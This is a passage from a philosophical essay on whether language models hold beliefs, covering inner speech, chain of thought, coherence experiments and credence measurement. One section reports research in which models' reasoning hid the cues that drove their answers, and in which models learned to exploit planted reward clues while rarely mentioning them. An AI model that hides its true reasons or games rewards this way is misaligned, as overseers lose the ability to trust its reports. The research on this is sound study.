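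Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert who dislikes karaoke is still an extravert, and a person can believe that dungarees are hideous without ever saying so in inner speech. Someone who lacks many of the dispositions typical of a given belief is an in-between case, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief. On this theory, lacking inner speech makes someone a slightly less typical believer but doesn't disqualify them.

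If a language model isn't conscious, it lacks feelings of surprise, confidence and doubt as well as inner speech. Schwitzgebel concludes that an entity with no experiences at all could be at best an in-between believer. His reason for including experience is practical. We want to know what a friend privately thinks of our new boyfriend's dungarees, as well as what she will say about them. This is a good reason when the believer is a friend, but a weaker one when it is a ticketing agent, since the user mainly cares which day it will book. Schwitzgebel has "no strong objection" to a practical argument for counting only behaviour.

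For systems whose consciousness is in doubt, he proposes a substitute, "belief*", which leaves out experience. A language model believes* something if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says so when asked directly.
- It often says so when the point bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it.
- It draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is about to write.
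- All this stays fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

Inner speech is not among the conditions for belief*. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then gave an explanation that ended with the correct answer, cobalt. He judged that models of that time had beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about matters like this. He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually. For example, if a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday and asks whether somebody has moved them, people will say it believed the pills were there.

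### People with little or no inner speech

If judging required inner speech, people with little inner speech would rarely judge anything. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, chosen from 1,037 questionnaire respondents. The participants remembered lists of five words, judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, switched between adding and subtracting 3 without a reminder of which came next, and told apart silhouettes of cats and dogs.

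| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes spelled alike, such as "bone" and "cone" | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes spelled differently, such as "drawer" and "door" | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Switching between adding and subtracting without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
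| Telling silhouettes apart | 95.6% | 95.5% |

The group with less inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. The differences on the other tasks were small and not statistically significant. The gap between the groups disappeared among participants who said they had talked out loud during the memory and rhyming tasks, which suggests that talking out loud can serve the same purpose as inner speech. These tasks don't measure belief, but the people with less inner speech kept track of alternating sums about as well as everyone else, so they were clearly keeping something in mind.

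Researchers disagree about whether anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, argues that Nedergaard and Lupyan have no compelling evidence of such people. In a reply to both, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), the psychologist Russell Hurlburt suggests that people with no or almost no inner speech exist and are probably common, though it may be impossible in practice to tell the two groups apart.

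Part of the difficulty is that people are bad at describing their own minds. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, describe a method that relies less on general impressions. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random about six times a day. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and interviewers discuss the notes with them within 24 hours. Participants get better at this over several days. In Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues' *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as the beeper did. According to *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, people asked at random moments report inner speech 20% of the time on average. In the Popular Science article *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, Hurlburt says the figure for individuals ranges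 from zero to 100%.

The strict requirement is implausible even if Lind is right. Someone who talks to themselves in one sampled moment out of fifty presumably recognises friends, plans meals and notices mistakes during the other forty-nine. Buckner similarly argues in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that if reasoning always required inner speech, a substantial part of the population couldn't reason, which he considers unlikely and uncharitable. A defender could say that these people have unconscious inner speech of the kind Kompa describes. That would save the requirement, but then the absence of a voice in the head would no longer be evidence that a person or a machine has no beliefs.

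### What interpretivism requires

Davidson ties thought closely to language, but he does not require inner speech. In "Thought and Talk" he requires a thinker to be able to interpret what other people say, and he denies that each thought needs its own sentence. Ulrike Pompe-Alama suggested that Davidson links thought to language because thinking feels like silent talking. Roskies (2015), in *Thought, Language, and Inner Speech*, rejects this reading, although she also rejects Davidson's conclusion about animals. Davidson's argument is about how people interpret one another and does not depend on what thinking feels like.

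Davidson's interpreter can't hear inner speech, so it matters to which beliefs the interpreter should ascribe only if it affects what a speaker says and does. The interpreter can take those effects into account without knowing their source. A woman with no inner voice who argues about museums, corrects her friends and admits her own mistakes passes all of Davidson's tests. Dennett requires even less, since he ascribes beliefs to dogs.

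An interpretivist who uses evidence from inside the head could treat inner speech as one more clue. Someone who says "Lovely, thank you" while silently saying "I'll never wear this" probably doesn't believe that the present is lovely. An interpretivist could also make inner speech a background condition for belief, but would then have to explain why people who report almost no inner speech still have beliefs. So interpretivism doesn't require inner speech. Davidson's version does require public language, which a language model may or may not use in his sense.

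### Questions for text-davinci-003

Whether language models lack inner speech is a further question. In an early attempt to answer it, *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, Mann and Gregory tested a close relative of the first ChatGPT. By their definition, a system has inner speech if it produces internal representations that are structured like language and that it can access. OpenAI didn't let outsiders look inside the model, so Mann and Gregory asked it questions that people would probably answer by talking to themselves.

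When Mann and Gregory asked the model whether it had inner speech, it answered that it did, consisting of "abstractions and logical thoughts". They then asked it to give only the last word of the answer it would otherwise have given. It answered "Armstrong" for the first man on the moon, and "Assistance" and, on a second try, "Helping" for the best thing about being an AI assistant. To do this, a person would presumably run through the rest of the sentence silently. But when Mann and Gregory asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", the model answered "Bells" instead of "sleigh", and for the second line of Gerard Manley Hopkins's "The Windhover" it answered "Hover" instead of "riding".

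The model also recognised that "dog" rhymes with "log" and "wood" with "could". It denied that "shorten" rhymes with the made-up word "lorten", though its explanation gave the vowel in both words as "o". Yet when asked for a rhyme for "lorten", it offered "forten".

Mann and Gregory found "at best mixed evidence" of inner speech. Each of the model's answers has at least two explanations. For example, it might have produced "Jingle" silently before writing "Bells", or it might just have picked a prominent word from the question. They also thought that all its answers made sense if it was a very advanced autocomplete system, and concluded that conversation is no longer a good guide to whether a machine has a mind. That conclusion goes too far, since being trained to complete text doesn't settle what a system does internally. But they were right that these tests couldn't settle whether the model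 had inner speech. Success at rhyming isn't strong evidence of an inner voice, since people with little inner speech still judged most rhymes correctly in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study. Failure isn't strong evidence against one either, because a text-only model receives tokens rather than sounds.

Their definition concerns what is inside the system, which researchers can now examine. Anthropic's researchers found the "Soccer" pattern in Claude before Claude named a sport. The pattern was internal, linked to a word and available for Claude to report, but it had no sentence structure, so it meets only part of the definition. The chain of thought that many 2026 models write before answering comes closer, because it has linguistic structure, the system generates it, and the model can use it. It is internal only if we count the text passed from one run of the network to the next as part of the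 system.

### A language model as the inner voice of something else

Buckner thinks a pure language model is a poor candidate for a thinker, because it blends the words of millions of writers and has no lasting memories, goals or point of view. But he suggests that it may be a good model of the human ability to talk, and that it could do for a larger system what inner speech does for a person.

He draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Young children often talk to themselves while they do something difficult, such as tying their shoes with the help of a rhyme about rabbit ears. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation that children grow out of. Vygotsky thought talking to themselves helps children remember the steps and stay focused on the goal, and that it gradually turns into muttering and then silent speech.

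Google's Inner Monologue robot system works in a similar way. One part describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model reads both and writes the next step. When told to move all the blocks into mismatched bowls, the system wrote down which block should go in which bowl and then worked through the list. When the experimenters made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, it proposed finding a lighter one. In another system, Tree of Thoughts, a language model writes several possible next steps, rates them and drops the bad ones. It solved 74% of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%.

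If Buckner is right, a language model's lack of inner speech matters no more than the lack of a second voice inside a person's inner voice. The candidate for belief would be the whole robot or agent, including its cameras, memory and tools. This fits Davidson's account, in which an interpreter looks for words and actions connected to shared objects. For example, both the robot and the interpreter can respond to a block that turns out to be too heavy. However, the proposal doesn't show that any existing system believes anything, and Buckner leaves open whether other parts of such a system would understand the sentences that the language model passes to them.

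### How chain of thought compares with inner speech

People often call a chain of thought an inner monologue, and the two do play quite similar causal roles. Buckner reports that adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, like the person who silently repeats "six". On one explanation Buckner discusses, a model's training text may connect A with B and B with C but never A with C, so writing down B lets the model get from A to C.

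But the words in a chain of thought sometimes help for a different reason. In another study that Buckner describes, researchers trained small models to write rows of dots before answering. The models then scored between 94% and 100% on problems that they couldn't solve without the dots. The dots contained no reasoning, but they apparently gave the network more positions at which to do computation that the text didn't show. Buckner wonders whether saying "um" does something similar for people.

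Inner speech and a chain of thought differ most obviously in privacy. A person can know about her own inner speech in a way nobody else can. Anyone with access to the system can read a chain of thought, and the network receives those same words as input. A chain of thought is therefore more like a child muttering as she ties her shoelaces, or a student working on scratch paper. The lack of privacy needn't make the chain less useful to the model, since talking aloud helped Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants as much as silent speech seems to have done.

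A chain of thought has a more clearly linguistic format than inner speech, since it normally consists of English words. Philosophers disagree about whether inner speech consists of words or only represents how they sound, and about whether it carries the words' meaning or merely accompanies a thought that does. Inner speech can also be very condensed, and Vygotsky thought it could shrink until hardly any words were left.

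The last difference is experience. People are usually aware of their inner speech, and often experience it in their own voice, with a tone of enthusiasm or annoyance. Nobody knows whether a model experiences anything when it writes a chain of thought. For Schwitzgebel this is the most important difference, because it determines whether writing the chain can count as one of the experiences that make up belief. It matters much less to Davidson or Dennett, who would want to know whether the chain is good evidence of what the model believes and why it acts.

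### Does the chain state what drove the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what led the model to its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and added a cue to the prompt that should have made no difference. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user said they thought a particular option was correct. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

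One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the bias, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football and answered yes. When the examples favoured A (here, "implausible"), it explained that the phrase isn't common in football and probably comes from American football or golf. This second explanation was fluent and relevant, but it was produced by the order of the options in the examples.

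Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but not well. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues asked the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a planted clue to a wrong answer earned reward. The models learned to exploit the clue in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

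Planted hints are unusual, and the problem may be much rarer without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model repeatedly answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, which suggests that something other than the arguments determined its answers. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length first.

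The difficulty of the task also matters. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave models hints that they could use only by working something out, and the chains almost always showed the models using them. A model can take up a hint like "the professor says A" in a single pass through the network and never mention it in the text. If it needs a long calculation to find out what the hint says, it usually has to write the calculation out. All these models are more than a year old, so the rates may be different for the models of late 2026.

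### What an unfaithful chain does to an interpretation

An interpreter who reads the chain about Rooney might conclude that the model believes "outside the eighteen" isn't a football phrase. That belief would not explain the model's answer, because the order of the options caused it. The model may not even hold the belief, since it generates the opposite claim when the examples are in a different order. Interpreters normally assume that speakers mean what they say, and these results show that the assumption can fail even when nothing in the text looks wrong.

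Unfaithful chains of thought don't show that interpretivism is false. Turpin's group discovered them by changing the questions and watching the answers, without looking at any activations. Davidson's interpreter uses the same kind of evidence and has to make sense of more than the chain of thought.

People also give false explanations of what they do. A shopper who always picks the jam at eye level may sincerely say that she picks it because it has more fruit. We still take her to have beliefs about jam, and we may ascribe to her a false belief about why she chose it. We can test her explanation by rearranging the shelf. Carruthers thinks people misjudge their own attitudes quite often, because they have to infer them from clues such as inner speech. The comparison with models is limited, because we know much less about what influences them than about what usually influences shoppers.

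An interpreter should also ask whether the model holds the sentences in its chain of thought true. Davidson's evidence for this is sincere assertion, and a chain of thought isn't clearly assertion. Training rewarded chains mainly for leading to good answers, whether or not they reported anything accurately. A student can likewise write "suppose x = 3" on scratch paper without believing that x is 3. To test whether the model believes what it wrote about football, the interpreter can ask it about the phrase in a fresh conversation and have it summarise a match report that contains the phrase. If the model treats the phrase as ordinary football talk everywhere else, it probably didn't believe the sentence in its chain.

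If a model's chains of thought had no stable connection to its answers on any subject, an interpreter could not identify its reasons and might not be able to ascribe any beliefs to it. An interpretivist would conclude that the model had few beliefs or none, and this would not count against interpretivism. A representationalist could reply that the model might still have beliefs that its chain of thought conceals, and would look for them in its activations.

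METR's result suggests that an interpreter should trust a chain most when the agent needed to write it to reach its decision. If the ticketing agent writes that it chose Tuesday because the user likes quiet museums, this could easily be an afterthought. If it compares three train timetables with the museum's entry slots and finds the one combination that works, it probably needed the text. The interpreter can check by changing one departure time in the chain and letting the agent continue from that point. If the agent books a different train, the written departure time influenced its choice.

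## Is model behaviour coherent enough to interpret?

An interpreter can learn something from changing a departure time in an agent's chain of thought only if the agent is otherwise consistent. Suppose it books the early train when the user writes "please book a train" and the late one when the user writes "book a train, please". Suppose it also tells half the people who ask that the museum is open on Mondays. Ascribing beliefs about trains or museums to it would not help anyone predict what it does next. Davidson would find no set of beliefs that makes sense of most of its behaviour, and Dennett would gain nothing from the intentional stance. Interpretivists who also require, say, the right history or internal states have the same problem, because they still need a pattern in what the system does.

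Goldstein and Levinstein thought the crucial question was whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them, and they found the data inconclusive. More recent experiments measure this stability directly. An interpreter shouldn't expect perfect stability, since people also give different answers when someone rephrases a question.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether an observer can predict a model's answers by assuming that it has a single degree of belief about the matter in question. In this study, from September 2026, they gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

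- Kidney disease: the model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey, including age, weight and smoking. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf: in this party game, villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The model reads a game from the viewpoint of one villager, and the unknown is whether another player, such as Jamie, is a werewolf.
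- Forecasting: the model reads the materials of a social science experiment with two conditions. The unknown is whether the average survey response was higher in Condition A.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three of them asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three framings. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. A third offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who cares only about expected points should accept a bet that wins $r$ points or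 loses one if

$$p\,r > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

With $r = 4$ this gives 20%, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

For each case, the observer infers a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief that the event is true. If the observer could use any rule to decode $z$, then $z$ could encode any behaviour, because its digits could list the 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple rules. The model's stated probability must equal $z$ on average, and a higher $z$ must always make the model more likely to act as if the event is true.

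In one version of the analysis, they used the same rule for every decision with a stated threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures the model's general leaning towards or against acting, and $\beta$ how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

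Suppose $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 3$ and $z = 0.6$, so that $\text{logit}(z)$ is about 0.41. If the threshold is 1/3, its logit is about −0.69. The gap is then 1.10, the right-hand side is 3.30, and the probability of acting is $1/(1 + e^{-3.30})$, or about 0.96. If the threshold is 2/3, which is higher than any that Smolin and Wilder used, the right-hand side is −0.86 and the probability falls to about 0.30. Other values of $\beta$ give very different behaviour:

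| $\beta$ | Probability of acting at $\tau = 1/3$ | Probability of acting at $\tau = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.05 |

A model with a $\beta$ of 0.5 acts almost the same whether the threshold is below or above its degree of belief, so its decisions reveal little about what it believes. A model with a $\beta$ of 10 almost always does what its belief and the instruction require.

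Smolin and Wilder tested the idea by fitting the rules on some cases and making predictions on new ones. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, and accuracy broadly rose with a model's general ability.

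The rule also worked in situations the observer had not seen before. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two domains and two framings, and it still predicted the strongest models' decisions very well in the remaining domain and framing. A kidney-risk calculator with a fixed routine for answering each prompt would also look perfectly coherent, yet few people would say that it has beliefs. But it couldn't answer questions about werewolves at all, so an observer couldn't use its decisions about patients to predict its answers there.

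Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions. If the models' statements had come from one opinion and their decisions from another, a second number should have helped.

Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts, which favours the weaker models. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Failing to give a usable answer is a kind of incoherence, so the real gap between these models may be larger than the reported one.

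### Framing effects and stated probabilities

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that Jamie is a werewolf, but rejects a bet that wins two points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one point otherwise. At that probability, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so rejecting it looks incoherent.

Smolin and Wilder looked for this by estimating the value of $z$ at which each model switches from declining to acting. If a model followed its instructions exactly, this value would match the threshold in the prompt under every framing. In weaker models, this value depended on the framing, and models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, which risk aversion could explain. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

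Even the weaker models' decisions rose and fell with $z$ under each framing. These models resemble a walker who can tell which of two hills is steeper but gives inconsistent estimates when asked for degrees and for a percentage gradient. The walker has beliefs about the hills but is bad at turning them into numbers. Smolin and Wilder cite Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz's 2023 work on GPT-3 among the early studies that found contradictory choices under different framings. That criticism no longer applies to the strongest models of 2026 when the decisions are simple yes-or-no ones.

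A mismatch between models' stated beliefs and their actions has lasted longer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it was given the same case and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

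If the stated probability sums up everything the model believes about the patient's condition, its decision should add no information about who is ill. If the model gives a group of patients a 30% probability of illness, and the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, it must be using information that the 30% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found that decisions added information for every model on every task. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

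This doesn't show that the models lack beliefs. An experienced nurse may say that two patients are equally likely to be ill and still watch the one who is ill more closely. We would conclude that her stated estimate leaves out part of what she thinks. An interpreter should treat a model's stated probabilities the same way, and Davidson's method of working out credences from preferences is designed to avoid relying on such reports. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success that an observer could get from all the other answers, so it is a good but imperfect measure of the belief.

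Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. The only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever. The researchers proved that if a model passes both of their tests, some nearly rational agent who really held the stated beliefs would behave identically. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass.

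### Probabilities that break the axioms

A model that gives Brazil a 0.6 chance of winning the World Cup and a 0.5 chance of not winning has broken a basic rule of probability. If it bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $1, it would spend $1.10 and get back $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' answers to questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, a narrower outcome should never be rated more likely than a broader one that includes it, and the same event should get the same probability under different descriptions. When they asked related questions in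 separate chats, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Inconsistency between chats was therefore still common in October 2026, including in a model released that year.

This need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding, because the two tests measure different things. A Dutch book needs only a small discrepancy. If a model's stated probabilities vary by two or three percentage points from chat to chat, they will rarely add up to exactly 1. But this variation hardly affects an observer's ability to tell that the model considers one patient much more likely to be ill than another. People also break the rules of probability, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Avoiding every Dutch book is therefore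 too strict a requirement for having beliefs.

Coherent answers within one chat are also weaker evidence than they look. With its earlier answer in view, a model that gave Brazil a probability of 0.6 can subtract 0.6 from 1. This shows that it can apply a rule of probability to its earlier answers, but not that it had a settled opinion about Brazil before anyone asked.

Yamin and colleagues provide a further reason to separate the axioms from the question of belief: a system can act on a degree of belief that doesn't fit neatly with its others. A model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. The models' probabilities were usually far from this average, and the models whose stated beliefs best fitted their decisions weren't necessarily the ones that came closest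 to it.

Beliefs should also change sensibly as evidence comes in. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Fabian Falck and colleagues in which language models violated a necessary condition for updating by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The condition is that a believer's current credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later. For example, someone who expects tomorrow's forecast to leave them, on average, 70% confident of rain should already be 70% confident. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), earlier research found that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

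Filbry and colleagues found that by 2026 a model's coherence depended greatly on whether it could reason before answering. In a game of Twenty Questions, they checked whether a model's opinions about the hidden animal followed from its own judgments about each answer. Models that had to state probabilities immediately drifted far from Bayes' rule after a few questions. When allowed to reason first, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the simple version of an invented world of proteins with fully specified probabilities, models that could reason calculated the correct answers almost exactly. So the older finding still applies to models that answer at once, but much less to models that reason first, which is how most people now use them.

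### Can anyone measure a model's credence?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. Researchers ask a model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or look up the probability it assigns to the token "Yes".

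A single reported figure depends partly on chance, because the software draws each token at random. Counting answers over many trials reduces the effect of chance, but the count still depends on the temperature, which the user sets. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, that might suggest a credence of about 95%. But changing the temperature can change the count, and presumably doesn't change what the model believes about the film. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "Yes" 75% of the time and "No" the rest, which is odds of 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 9 to 1, so the model says "Yes" 90% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it says "Yes" about 63% of the time.

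Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 may be the natural choice, since developers typically use it in training. But they see no positive reason to expect the frequency of an answer to match a credence, and there is good reason to expect it not to. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely and can answer only "rain" or "no rain" should say "rain" every time.

Token probabilities have a different problem as a measure of credence, because they apply to tokens rather than propositions. A model can agree by writing "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of these answers. The model might also write "probably", and it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one credence. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

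These are strong objections to treating any single output as the model's credence. Smolin and Wilder avoid most of them by using a temperature of 1 throughout, inferring $z$ from many kinds of answer, and then measuring how much each kind reveals. However, Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause what a system does, and $z$ might only summarise the behaviour. They argue that most researchers who write about models' confidence have such states in mind, because these researchers want models to report their internal confidence honestly. By contrast, *BASIL* (2025), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities that researchers get by asking for them, and makes no assumption about internal states.

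Interpretivists need to find the pattern before they ascribe a credence, but not a separate state behind it. Counting the answers to one question is a poor way to look for the pattern, for the reasons Keeling and Street give in their objections.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Goldstein and Lederman hold that each conversation is a separate agent. If so, a model that gives conflicting probabilities for Brazil in separate chats has not contradicted itself. But there are other views of what holds the beliefs.

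In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates for what to interpret. One is the model, meaning the network with its fixed weights, but it runs thousands of conversations at once and behaves very differently across them. A particular piece of hardware is an even weaker candidate, because a data centre in New York might process one message of a conversation and another in Texas the next, while each chip also handles other people's conversations. The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

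David Chalmers goes further, writing in his abstract for the Simons Foundation that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". On this view, the same entity continues even if the company switches models partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model has to read the transcript from the beginning and build up its own activations. In one of their examples, Claude has planned to end a line with "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it". If another model took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", it might aim for "habit" instead, because the transcript doesn't record the original plan. This is a good objection for representationalists. It matters less to an interpretivist who considers only behaviour, provided that the new model acts on the same information about museums and trains.

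The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a model is a lasting believer even within a single conversation. He argues that little more than the transcript connects each step of the computation with the next, so users are under a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also passes on a great deal of internal information. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information, such as the plan to write "rabbit", functions as an intention.

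The beliefs might instead belong to a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Long conversations can push a model into a different character, which Chalmers calls "Aura", that insists it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and edited the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the text. They then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The persona was therefore partly in the activations, and an interpreter with only the transcript would have missed the cause of the change.

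Beckmann and Butlin think there are two serious ways to count personas. One treats each stretch of a conversation in which a persona is active as a separate mind, so a chat that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. This makes each mind more coherent, but Aura would come into existence already able to draw on everything the assistant had learned from the user. The other treats every appearance of Aura in a given model as the same mind. If two users told Aura conflicting things about the news, that mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison doesn't help an interpreter much, because they would still have to look at the individual conversation to predict what Aura will say about the news.

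Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So a conversation in which the model's reasoning led it to suspect Jamie differs systematically from one in which it didn't, even though both started from the same transcript. But answers from one conversation still helped to predict answers in another.

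These results suggest that no single candidate holds all the beliefs. Nearly every conversation with a model will reflect that Paris is the capital of France, so an interpreter can ascribe that belief to the model. A suspicion about Jamie belongs to the conversation that produced it, and the conviction of being conscious belongs to Aura. On this approach, some of Filbry and colleagues' Dutch books are disagreements between conversations rather than contradictions. But an interpretivist can't keep dividing believers this way without limit. If every answer had its own believer, no believer could be incoherent, and ascribing beliefs wouldn't help predict anything.

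### Truth and a shared world

On Dennett's view, Smolin and Wilder's results are strong evidence that the best models of 2026 have beliefs about the kinds of question they tested. Davidson would want more, starting with wider coherence. His interpreter has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together. Smolin and Wilder read the answers as ordinary English and told the model what to aim for in 12 of the 13 decisions, so they mostly had to work out only its beliefs. They also studied one proposition at a time, and didn't test whether a model that suspects Jamie of being a werewolf also expects Jamie to protect the other werewolf, which is the sort of connection Davidson's holism requires.

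Smolin and Wilder's main test also doesn't measure whether a model's opinions are true. A model that consistently judged healthy patients sick and sick patients healthy would be just as predictable from a single number. In an appendix, they check whether models' decisions contain information about the true outcome that $z$ leaves out, and they find very little for the capable models. But a model whose opinions had no connection with the facts would pass this check too. Davidson would give more weight to plain matters than to hidden ones, so misreading the age in a patient's profile would count heavily against a model, while misjudging whether the patient has kidney disease would count much less.

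Davidson thinks the belief that explains an action must be among its causes. The branching experiment gives some evidence of this. Smolin and Wilder sampled the reasoning at random and replayed it word for word, so differences between branches must come from what the model had written. But the experiment doesn't show that anything corresponding to $z$ is itself a cause. Davidson also thinks that beliefs get their content from what causes them, and no patient was present for the model and the interpreter to respond to together. An invented profile with the same details would have produced the same answers.

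Werewolf comes closest to what Davidson wanted, because all the players can read and respond to the same public discussion, although each also has private information, such as their role. The models that Smolin and Wilder tested only read about the games afterwards. A model that played live could accuse Jamie in front of the others and respond to Jamie's defence. In these games, the players learn someone's role as soon as they vote that person out. If Jamie turned out to be an ordinary villager, an interpreter could see whether the model admitted its mistake, and whether it also gave up the suspicions about other players that had depended on its suspicion of Jamie.

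## What to ascribe when a model's words and its internal states disagree

A model that plays Werewolf on the werewolves' side has to lie. It may accuse Jamie of being a werewolf even though its instructions name the real ones, and the other players can judge it only by its words and votes. Researchers can also examine its activations, which sometimes seem to contradict what it says.

Suppose the ticketing agent tells a user that the museum is open on Mondays. Researchers apply a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones to the agent's activations at that moment, and the probe classifies the statement as false. What does the agent believe?

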